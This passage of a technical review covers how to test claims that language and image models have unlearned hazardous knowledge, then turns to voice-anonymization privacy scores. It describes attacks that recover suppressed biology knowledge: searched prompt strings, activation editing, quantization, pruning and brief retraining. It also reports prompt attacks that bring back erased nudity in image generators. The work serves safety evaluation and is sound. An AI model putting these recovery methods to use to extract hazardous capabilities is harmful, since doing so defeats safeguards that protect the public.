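Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO because its scores recovered least, but two of their other results weaken that reading. NPO had reduced the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, so part of the missing accuracy may reflect general damage. All three models also recovered completely after training on 1,000 retain-set samples.

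### Rephrased and translated questions

Anyone who can use the model can rephrase a question. If a rephrased question gets the right answers, even the claim that the model no longer expresses the unlearned knowledge is false.

Even a trivial change to the prompt can change the test result. While preparing their DPO model, Łucki and colleagues found that one version scored 28.7% when the questions included chat formatting markers and 46.8% without them. Another version scored 38.2% with the markers and 26.2% without. A developer who tested only the lower-scoring format could have reported near-complete success for either version.

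Translating the test questions shows whether unlearning extends beyond the language of the forget set. A low score in another language is weak evidence of removal if the original model also scored low in it, as it may in languages where it performs worse on the subject. The evaluator should therefore compare the two models' scores in each language.

Even when none of these questions recovers the information, the evidence that it was removed is weak. All three models in the table scored close to chance on ordinary questions. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which tested several unlearning methods, also found that further training was a substantially stronger attack than changing the prompt.

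### Reading and editing activations

An evaluator who can see the activations can use the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's output into word probabilities the same way the model converts its final layer's output. If the right answer appears there, the model still computes it and later layers suppress it. In the original Zephyr, correct answers became readable at layer 19. The logit lens recovered much of the DPO model's accuracy but almost none of the RMU model's.

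Łucki and colleagues next compared the original model's activations with the RMU model's and found the average direction in which they differed at each layer. When they subtracted this direction at each layer as the RMU model ran, it scored 64.7%, as high as the original. One direction per layer can't hold the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The logit lens had missed it because of the noise that RMU adds.

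This test works best with a copy of the original model, which a real attacker may not have. Łucki and colleagues therefore also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous and harmless text. The RMU model then scored between 52.5% and 54.6%.

Probes can mislead in the same way as the logit lens. *Compared to What?* (2026) evaluates unlearning tests on models built so that certain facts are present, absent or only suppressed. It argues that a test cannot certify removal if it cannot distinguish suppressed facts from absent ones. NPO reduced what linear probes could decode to the level of a model without the facts on both models studied, and RMU did so on one, Qwen3. Only one signal, over-suppression, flagged every unlearned model. The name suggests that these models avoid a fact more strongly than a model that never learned it.

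### Searched inputs

An evaluator can have a program search for a string of text that makes the model answer any question placed after it, instead of rewording questions by hand. The search uses the model's weights to work out which changes to the string help, but the finished string is ordinary input that anyone who obtains it can use on a hosted copy of the same model. If the search succeeds, it shows that people who can only ask the model questions can get the knowledge, provided that someone else finds the string.

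RMU's developers had reported that a standard search method called GCG failed against it. Łucki and colleagues changed the quantity the search optimizes, and the RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. They warn that the noise RMU adds disrupts the standard search and makes the unlearning look better than it is.

A higher score doesn't always mean a useful model. The strings that restored the highest multiple-choice scores did not always restore conversation. Some strings restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. A long string can also itself contain information about the answers.

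### Compressing the weights

People often compress published models to run on smaller computers, usually by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. This rounding can accidentally undo unlearning. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and the permitted values are multiples of 0.1, both versions round to 0.3 and the change disappears. Unlearning that preserves general ability tends to make small changes, which rounding is most likely to erase. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists quantization among the known ways of restoring supposedly unlearned knowledge.

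Rounding a model's weights gives unusually clean evidence because it requires no text about the removed subject. If the rounded model scores well above the unrounded one on that subject, the weights still contained the knowledge after unlearning.

Pruning, another form of compression, sets some weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. Pruning 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score to 54.0%. This is slightly weaker evidence than the rounding result because the evaluator uses hazardous text to choose the weights.

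### Further training

In a relearning test, the evaluator trains the unlearned model a little more and measures how much of the knowledge returns. Recovery after training on unrelated text is the clearest evidence that the model still held the knowledge, because such text is unlikely to teach the answers.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains why NPO is so easy to reverse. It leaves the model at a sharp minimum of its training objective, where even a small change to the weights raises the objective steeply. Some newer methods therefore simulate the attack during unlearning:

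min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + L_retain(θ) ].

The inner step finds the change δ to the weights θ, of size at most ρ, that restores the most knowledge. The outer step then adjusts θ so that even this change has little effect.

Relearning tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any unlearned model, while Adafactor destroyed the general ability of all of them. Neither result measures the robustness of the unlearning. An evaluator should therefore include a weakly unlearned model as a positive control and discard any setting that fails to recover that model's knowledge.

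### Using further training as an upper estimate

Testing a model with stronger access can help estimate what attackers with weaker access might achieve. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five input attacks and six attacks on the weights or activations against 65 models. All were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned biology, and eight methods were used to make them. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores and conversation scores (out of 10) for some of these models.

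| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two training attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed an input attack that most of the team could not see. The training attacks matched or beat it on 60 models.

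Further training therefore gives a reasonable upper estimate of what input attacks can recover, though the exceptions show that it is not a guarantee. If several well-tuned training attacks recover little, unknown input attacks probably will too. The estimate can also be far too high. For representation rerouting, training restored 66%, but the best input attack reached only 28%. The 66% describes the risk from someone who has the weights. For a hosted model, it indicates that the knowledge is still present and that a new input attack might recover more of it.

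The training was short, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these runs used biology papers, which could have taught the models something, but one step on 64 examples is unlikely to have taught them enough to explain gains that large.

### Where the newest methods stand

Some methods published in 2026 damage the model less or resist relearning better, but they usually have another weakness. BLADE stops unlearning a word once the model is uncertain enough about it, and repairs damage to performance on the retain set before each forgetting step. On a collection of news articles, it stayed stable with a forget set four times as large and through four successive rounds of unlearning, while the best competing method collapsed in both cases. These results concern damage to the model and do not show whether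 an attack could recover the removed knowledge.

BLADE also keeps its changes in a low-rank adapter, small matrices added to the original weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as a benefit that switching off the adapter leaves the original model intact. For a published model, this would be a serious flaw if the developer shipped the adapter separately, because any recipient could remove it and recover what was unlearned. The developer has to merge the adapter into the weights before release, and the evaluator should test the merged version.

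*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a relearning test. After three passes through samples from the forget set, a Zephyr model unlearned with NPO rose from 26% to 51% on WMDP-Bio, while a model treated with the paper's own method stayed at 26%. This suggests that the method resists one kind of training, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone. A method can also prevent relearning by making training ineffective, and another optimizer or learning rate might get around that.

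Unlearning methods that resist recovery attacks often reduce a model's general ability. *Distance Is Not Enough* proposes FRP, which leaked much less forgotten information under relearning than RMU and NPO. But even before the attack, FRP's utility score was 0.405, compared with 0.593 for a model trained without the forget set. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) found the same trade-off in models that handle images and text. Recovery attacks succeeded least often against one method, at 8.79% on average, but that method scored only 35.12 for general capability. The method that best preserved general capability was much easier to attack.

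### Collapse mistaken for removal

A model that can no longer do anything well will also fail questions about the forget set, and a short relearning test may not restore its performance. An evaluator who tests only the removed subject could then mistake a broken model for a successful removal.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested this with twelve unlearning methods. They asked the models questions about the removed subjects, related subjects such as virology and computer security, and unrelated subjects. They then put eleven of the models through the same short relearning. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The losses are relative to the original model's accuracy, and the last column gives the change in accuracy on the removed subjects after relearning.

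| Methods | Loss on removed subjects | Loss on related subjects | Change after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | under 2% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 9–54% | 7–49% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 55–59% | 57–59% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

The top and bottom rows show the least recovery in the last column, but neither reflects successful unlearning. The models in the top row had forgotten nothing, so they had nothing to regain. Those in the bottom row regained almost nothing because they had collapsed. Their perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was hundreds or thousands of times higher than before. Recovery was 27.4 points for RMU and 30.2 for Adaptive-RMU.

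Ataee and Triantafillou also propose a measure of what happened inside each model. For every weight, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a collection of texts, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They then compute how far this sensitivity profile F has moved after unlearning:

shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖.

On general text, the shift was at most 2.2% for the methods in the middle row and at least 11.4% for the collapsed ones. According to the paper, a shift doesn't show whether knowledge was removed. Ordinary tests of general ability agreed closely with the measure in detecting collapse, so an evaluator can start with those.

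The same method can affect models differently. RMU barely changed the internal profile of Qwen3-32B, but on Zephyr it changed the profile for related subjects at least as much as for the removed ones.

Further training can recover unlearned knowledge even when unlearning has damaged a model's fluency. In tests by Che and colleagues, models unlearned with gradient difference and with TAR could barely hold a conversation. Further training restored the gradient difference model to 67% on WMDP-Bio, but the TAR model to only 36%. Poor fluency therefore doesn't fully explain TAR's resistance, but it makes the result hard to interpret and the model of little use.

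Multiple-choice scores don't show every form of collapse. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies models that write by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. Strong suppression lowered these models' measured accuracy, but it also largely disabled their ability to generate text. Evaluators should therefore test the model's free writing as well as its multiple-choice answers.

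One possible check is to repair the collapsed model first by training it on general text until its MMLU score returns to near its old level. The evaluator then asks about the removed subject and repeats the relearning test. If the knowledge comes back along with general ability, the collapse had hidden it. If general ability doesn't return, the test can't establish whether the knowledge was removed.

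### Image models

Developers also try to make image generators forget concepts. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a published text-to-image model. The table shows how often nudity appeared without an attack and under three attacks (RAB, UD and CCE).

| Model | No attack | RAB | UD | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.73% | 90.52% | 90.27% | 94.73% |
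| ESD | 3.15% | 35.79% | 43.15% | 86.31% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 0.00% | 3.40% | 66.31% |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 16.84% | 37.89% | 13.68% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 4.21% |

Without an attack, ESD looks almost as good as AdvUnlearn, but under the CCE attack, ESD is nearly as vulnerable as the original model. AdvUnlearn resists the RAB and UD attacks but fails under CCE.

The attacks need different levels of access to the model. RAB uses a separate text encoder to search for prompts that bring back the erased concept, so it doesn't need the image model. UD also searches for prompts, but uses the erased model's weights to guide the search. CCE uses a few example pictures of the concept to train a new vector, like the ones an image generator makes from each word of a prompt, but matching no existing word. The attacker needs the model's weights for this training and must be able to feed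 the new vector directly into the model, but doesn't change the weights.

AdvUnlearn trains the model to withstand adversarial prompts, which probably explains the difference. The vectors of real words cover only a small part of what the model can accept as input. For a service that accepts only text, the relevant results are those under RAB and UD. For published weights, the 66.31% is enough to reject the claim of removal. STEREO is the only method in the table that withstands all three attacks, but it was also trained against such attacks, so an evaluator should look for a different kind of attack to test it with.

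Image classifiers can similarly retain a class they appear to have forgotten. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found that pictures of a forgotten class still formed a cluster in the network's features, the vectors just before its final decision. Ordinary relearning had mostly failed to restore the class, but they easily restored the accuracy by replacing the final layer's weights for that class with the average features of a few pictures.

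This attack also needs a reference network. It draws on a technique for recognizing new classes from a few examples, so it may work on a network that never saw the class. Only a higher success rate on the unlearned network than on the reference network would suggest that information from the forget set remains.

### Tests for each kind of release

The tests in the second column use access that recipients have, so a success there is direct evidence against a claim of resistance. The tests in the third column use more access than recipients have, so a success there is a warning.

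| Release | Tests that can refute the claim | Tests that serve as warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Service that accepts and returns text | Rephrased, translated and reformatted questions; searched strings, including ones found on similar open models | Editing activations; further training |
| Service that also returns probabilities | The same, plus the probabilities of all answer options and of text from the forget set | Editing activations; further training |
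| Service that lets customers train the model | The same, plus further training on any data the operator permits, including harmless data | Editing activations; unrestricted training |
| Published language model | All of the above, plus reading activations, rounding, pruning, and further training with several optimizers, learning rates and datasets | None: recipients have full access |
| Published image generator | Searched prompts, trained input vectors, rounding and further training | None: recipients have full access |

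For every release, the evaluator should also measure general ability and knowledge of related subjects, before and after each attack that changes the model. The tests for published weights also apply to a hosted service if its developer considers theft of the weights a realistic threat.

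## Separating recovered knowledge from knowledge the test supplied

A strong attack can make a removal look less complete than it is, because the evaluator may give the model the answers while searching for a helpful prompt or training it further. Feng and colleagues argue that much of the evidence against unlearning is therefore inconclusive.

### What a searched prompt can carry

Their main example is the attack in which Łucki and others searched for a string that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so by their count, answering 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions takes about

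1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The string had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, enough to contain the answers.

The string would actually need much less. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right for free, and the string doesn't have to indicate which of its answers are correct. The minimum for 55% accuracy is

2 − H₂(0.45) − 0.45 log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29 bits per question,

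or about 380 bits in total.

But the count shows only that the string could have held the answers. The search used fewer than ten samples, and even if all of them were test questions, their answers amount to less than 20 bits. Information about the other answers had to come from a model used in the search. If it came from the unlearned model, the attack correctly showed that the knowledge was still there. But the search also pulled the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which knew the answers, so some of the information could have come from the original model.

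To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfit, then used seven questions to search for a prefix that worked well on this copy. Putting the prefix before each question raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The copy had seen every answer, so the prefix may have passed some of them to the ordinary model.

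A prefix can also raise the score without containing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study of models trained without text on dangerous biology, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A prefix that made the model favour long options could therefore account for part of the 14-point rise. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could use the same seven questions to search for a second prefix on the ordinary model. Only the difference between the two prefixes' scores would be evidence that the overfitted copy had supplied answers.

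### Patterns and formats

Further training can also supply knowledge. When Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on some fictitious authors, its scores on others rose. Phi-1.5 predated the dataset, so the gain must have come from the question format or from patterns in the answers. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

The measured recovery also depends on how the evaluator reads the model's answer. One method picks the most probable letter from A to D, and another compares the average log probability of each answer's words. Further training restored the original accuracy under the first method but not the second, especially for models unlearned with NPO. The searched string gave 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it wrote the answer. Another test searched for short prompts that make a model write the correct answer. In that test,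 NPO made the answers easier to extract than before unlearning, while RMU made them harder.

Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these results. An evaluation should put as little new information as possible into the model ("minimal information injection") and cover the ways people will use it ("downstream task awareness"). They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget" and report results in several formats.

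The first principle needs a more exact measure than the number of bits available to the attacker. Let z be the removed answers, θ the unlearned weights, and A everything else the attacker uses. What the attacker can learn splits into two parts:

I(z; θ, A) = I(z; A) + I(z; θ | A).

The first term is the information the attack materials provide by themselves, and the second is what the weights add. The budget should limit I(z; A) rather than the total number of bits in the materials. Ten paragraphs on unrelated subjects contain far more than 1,430 bits, but almost none of that information concerns viruses. Counting all those bits would rule out the clearest test available, which is further training on unrelated text.

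The second principle is sound, but a test can be conclusive even when formats disagree. Recovering the knowledge in one format refutes a claim that nobody can recover it, provided that a model without the knowledge does not improve as much in that format.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that keeps I(z; A) small. They collect facts that the original model knows, none of which helps in guessing another, and split them at random into a training set T and a validation set V. The developer unlearns both sets. The attacker then retrains the model on T and tests it on V. A high score on V suggests that the facts in V were hidden rather than removed, because T does not contain them.

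Because the facts are independent, the attack can also be much longer. In an ordinary relearning test, more training on the removed subject raises the risk of teaching the model the answers. Deeb and Roger could train on 628 facts for six passes, at six learning rates, and still test on 157 others. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of facts from its original training: the years of historical events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions.

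Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V,

with both models retrained on T first. Retraining the original as well removes the benefit of practice with the format from the comparison, at least if both models benefit equally. For RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning cost no more than 5% of accuracy on other material.

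A model that knows none of the facts can still have a recovery rate above zero. Guessing among four options gives it a score of 25%, so its recovery rate is 25% if the original model scores 100% and 36% if the original scores 70%. It would be clearer to take the score of a model that never had the facts but received the same training on T, and subtract it from both the numerator and the denominator.

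Deeb and Roger measured that score for only one dataset, made of random names and birth years. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after training on T. The small excess over the 25% expected by chance could come from choosing the best of several runs. For the other datasets, they assumed independence, and retraining on WMDP questions could teach a model to favour long options. Recovery was also high for historical events, where a preference for long options cannot explain the results because every option is a year.

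No model knows the invented birthdays in advance, so Deeb and Roger first had to teach them by fine-tuning. Unexpectedly, the recovery rate after unlearning stayed high for RMU but fell below 35%, close to the floor, for the other two methods. Recently added facts may be stored more superficially in the network and be easier to remove. Invented facts let an evaluator be certain that the facts are independent, but success in removing them may not carry over to facts from the original training.

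As a positive control, Deeb and Roger built a model known to retain hidden birthdays. They taught the facts while training only the first half of the layers, then unlearned them while changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83% on V. The attack could still miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model, because recovering T would then not recover V. The design also does not suit skills such as writing code, because nobody can divide them into independent halves.

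### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

When the attack materials contain the answers, the evaluator can give a reference model the same training and check whether the unlearned model learns the subject faster.

Suppose an evaluator trains both models on public documents about the removed subject and tests them as training proceeds. The scores below are invented.

| Training steps | Unlearned model | Reference model |
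|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 50% | 28% |
| 100 | 57% | 36% |
| 400 | 60% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 61% |

After 2,000 steps, the two models score almost the same. An evaluator who tested only the unlearned model at the end might report that 36 points of knowledge had returned, although the documents teach a new model nearly as much. The early steps are more informative. After 20 steps, the unlearned model has gained 24 points and the reference model 2, so most of the 24 points probably came from knowledge already in the unlearned model's weights. The unlearned model also reaches 50% in one-twentieth as many steps.

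The comparison assumes that a model learns facts faster when it already partly knows them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports evidence for this from fine-tuning a model on medical terms and their identifier codes. The model learned pairs fastest when it already partly knew them but could not reliably produce them.

The two models should have the same architecture and similar general ability, and each should get the learning rate that suits it best. Lee and colleagues, for instance, attack each model at several learning rates and compare the models using the most successful attack on each at each number of steps.

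An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the reference model. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made image generators forget a class, then trained them on 20 images of it for 50 steps. They divided the change in the share of generated images showing the class by the change in a reference model. For faces, where the removed class was men, the ratio was 1.33 to 1.53, so the class was still partly stored. For handwritten digits it was at most 0.32, which they interpret as a sign of successful unlearning.

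The digit result could also arise if the methods made the model harder to train without removing its knowledge. Gradient ascent, which had the lowest ratio, zero, damaged the generator so badly that its images were unrecognizable. The other methods did less damage or none, but the same explanation may apply to them. The evidence is also limited, with one attack per model and 128 generated images per measurement.

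### Counting what the training supplied

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that could serve as an injection budget. It adds up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i before the model learns from it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Training on random labels gives a value near zero, because nothing the model memorizes helps with new examples.

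Suppose an unlearned model guesses among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and training on 10 questions lowers its loss on new questions to 1.2 bits. The model has absorbed about 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits from training, but its improvement over 1,273 new questions totals about 1,000 bits. Eight bits cannot contain that many unrelated facts, so the facts must already have been in the model, unless it learned a rule that helps with every question, such as choosing the longest option. The possibility of such a rule is another reason to use independent facts and answers that the model has to write out.

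### When training a reference model costs too much

If the unwanted data entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat that stage without it. For data from the original training, a reference model may cost as much as the product. Mandal and Gottwald skipped the comparison for their largest generator for this reason. An evaluator has several weaker substitutes:

- Use a public pair. O'Brien and colleagues released models of the same design trained with and without filtering. An evaluator can unlearn the unfiltered one and see how its relearning compares with the filtered one's. This tests the unlearning method but not the developer's own model.
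- Train a small pair. This costs less, but the result may not hold for a larger model.
- Split independent facts into T and V, as Deeb and Roger do. The original model then provides the upper comparison, and chance the lower one.
- Compare facts within the unlearned model. Measure how quickly it learns removed facts and how quickly it learns facts of the same form that it cannot have known, such as discoveries published after its training data ended. Faster learning of the removed facts suggests that traces remain, though they may also be easier to infer from what the model was allowed to keep. (This one is a proposal, not an established test.)

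### Models closer to real absence

Filtering the training data produces the closest thing to a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a biology list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability.

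They then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The models resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

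This weakens the objection that models learn the subject from the relearning test itself. If a filtered model learns so little from 10,000 steps on relevant text, an unlearned model is unlikely to have learned most of the subject in a few steps. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, and it can't replace a matched reference because the models and training recipes differ.

To keep shortcuts out of the scores, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. One attack, which altered the activations directly, raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on this second test. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models how to handle multiple-choice questions rather than any biology.

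The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. In such an open-book test, the evaluator deliberately supplies the knowledge, so success is not evidence of what the weights store. The result still matters to a developer whose users can attach a search tool.

Distillation is an alternative that takes less compute. Lee and colleagues first unlearn a model, then train a new, randomly initialized model to imitate its outputs. The new model copies the behaviour but not the weights that held the hidden knowledge. In their experiments on removing either Korean or multiplication and division from small models, the distilled models relearned the removed skill much more slowly over 500 steps than models that were only unlearned. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

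A variant called UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a new one:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

N is random noise, β scales it, and α sets how much of the old weights θ to discard. More damage slows relearning but requires more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtering on the small models with 60–80% as much computing power. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, it slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled Gemma on too little data. They also tested relearning for 500 steps, a much milder attack than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used.

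*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a model that handles images and text was resistant to relearning. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten data raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Without a reference model's curve for comparison, such a small gain could mean either that the knowledge was missing or that the retraining had little effect.

### The matching controls for probes

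A probe can also learn a task that the representation does not usefully encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

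| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one could have done almost as well by memorizing words.

Hewitt and Liang recommend selective probes for studying what a network has learned. In a removal test, choosing a smaller probe for its selectivity would weaken the attack. A correct prediction is equally useful to a recipient of the representations whether it relies on what the network learned or what the probe learned. The evaluator should keep the strongest probe and test it on people who were not in its training data, so that memorizing individuals cannot help.

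*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a probe's score on the random-label control may not come from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word makes the random labels easier to learn, so the score reflects the representation too.

Shuffling labels within groups gives a more specific control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict from a language model's internal state whether that state will lead to a correct answer. Earlier states lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. An evaluator of erased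 biographies could similarly shuffle sex labels within each occupation. This preserves the link between sex and occupation, so any advantage of the real probe comes from something in the vectors other than occupation.

Comparing probes on trained and untrained encoders helps show whether training added an attribute. *No Training Required* (2019) found that sentence encoders with random weights came close to trained ones on tasks that depend mainly on spotting certain words. If a probe does equally well on both kinds of encoder, training probably did not add the attribute, but a recipient can still recover it. *Probing with Noise* (2022) uses a probe trained on random vectors as a baseline. Such a probe can learn only how common each label is.

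The right comparison for a claim that a model has forgotten its training data is a trained encoder that never saw that data. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognizer on 100 speakers and a reference model on 95 of them. They then trained probes to tell whether a recording came from a speaker in the training data, and tested them on new recordings of the five omitted speakers. In the early layers, the probes were more than 80% accurate on both models, so their accuracy reflected differences between voices rather than memory of the training data. At the sixth layer, accuracy was 75% on the original model and 52% on the reference model, and only that gap was evidence that training had left a trace of the five speakers.

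## Choosing the score and the size of the test

An anonymizer with an EER of 40% would have qualified for the highest privacy class of the 2024 challenge, yet it could leave a third of its users with no protection. Suppose an attacker recognizes every recording by that third and can only guess about everyone else. It accepts all the same-speaker pairs it recognizes, plus a random 40% of all other pairs. It misses 60% of the same-speaker pairs from the other two thirds of users, which is 40% of all same-speaker pairs, and wrongly accepts 40% of the different-speaker pairs. Its EER is therefore 40%, the same as for an attacker with a slight advantage on every speaker.

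### Success with few false matches

The EER also measures the attack at a threshold that few real attackers would choose. An attacker who compares a recording with 10,000 known speakers at an error rate of 35% gets about 3,500 false matches. At a threshold with a false-match rate of 0.01%, they get about one. A more relevant score for such a search is the share of same-speaker pairs that the attacker still matches at the stricter threshold.

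Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, attacked B5 with a network adapted to anonymized speech. When the attacker averaged the vectors of 30 enrollment recordings, as the standard attacker does, its EER was 36.3%. When it compared the trial with each recording separately and kept the highest similarity, the EER barely changed, at 35.1%. But at a false-match rate of 0.01%, the share of same-speaker pairs it caught rose from 0.18% to 18.83%. (The paper's text assigns this comparison to 60 enrollment recordings, its table to 30.)

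This score needs a very large test. Tsaprazlis and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, half of them from different speakers, so only five false matches determined the threshold. Tomashenko and colleagues report 20,653 different-speaker pairs in the 2024 challenge, where only two false matches would determine it. An evaluator with that little data should use a false-match rate of 1% instead.

### Linking and singling out

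Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, derive two scores from a 2014 opinion by European privacy regulators. The French regulator validated them. (All the researchers are affiliated with Nijta, a voice anonymization company.)

- Linkability is the probability that, among N enrolled speakers, the right one has the highest similarity to the trial. A random guess succeeds with probability 1/N.
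- Singling out is the probability that a similarity threshold, set to match one speaker on average, matches exactly one, whoever it is. In a large group, chance alone gives about 37%.

The baseline B1 was tested with an attacker trained on its output. With one recording per speaker, linkability was 77% among 20 enrolled speakers and 21% among 10,000. The lower figure is 2,100 times the rate of a random guess, compared with 15 times for the higher one. The EER hardly changed with the size of the group. A linkability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives the number of enrolled speakers and the amount of speech, and both should match the planned release.

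The 2014 opinion's third criterion is whether someone could infer further information about a person. Vauquier and colleagues leave it out because they consider such an attack on speech highly unrealistic today. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft update of the opinion, keep all three criteria, so good scores for linkability and singling out alone would not be enough to pass. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

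The draft also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it, which an average over people cannot establish.

### Which speakers are exposed

Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, computed linkability for each of 4,949 speakers. They attacked B3 and B5 with three semi-informed networks, using one, three or five recordings per speaker, for a total of 18 configurations. In each configuration, they averaged 55 linking attempts per speaker, against groups of 21 to 22,024 enrolled people. Many speakers scored close to zero and many others close to 100%.

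This does not seem to be simply because some people have recognizable voices. Dufour and colleagues listed the speakers in the top and bottom quarters of each configuration, and found that only 5 were easy to link in all 18 and only 166 were hard to link in all 18. About 87% were easy to link at least once, and 92% were hard to link at least once.

The speaker's own voice still seems to matter. When only the attacker changed, the speakers on both "easy" lists made up about 39% of those on either list. When only the anonymizer changed, the figure was about 29%. Two unrelated lists, each with a quarter of the speakers, would give 14%. (Many speakers scored exactly 0% or 100%, so the real lists may not contain exactly a quarter.)

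A developer therefore cannot use one attack to find the vulnerable speakers, withhold their recordings and declare the rest safe. The evaluator should report the spread of risk across speakers for every attacker. In a small test, chance can also make one speaker look unusually exposed. The 2024 evaluation has about 34 same-speaker pairs per enrolled speaker. If the attacker's true rate of recognising these pairs were 50% for every speaker, sampling error alone would make the worst of 29 speakers look about 17 percentage points more exposed than average. To avoid this, the evaluator can identify exposed speakers using one set of recordings and measure their risk on another.

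### Disclosure in bits

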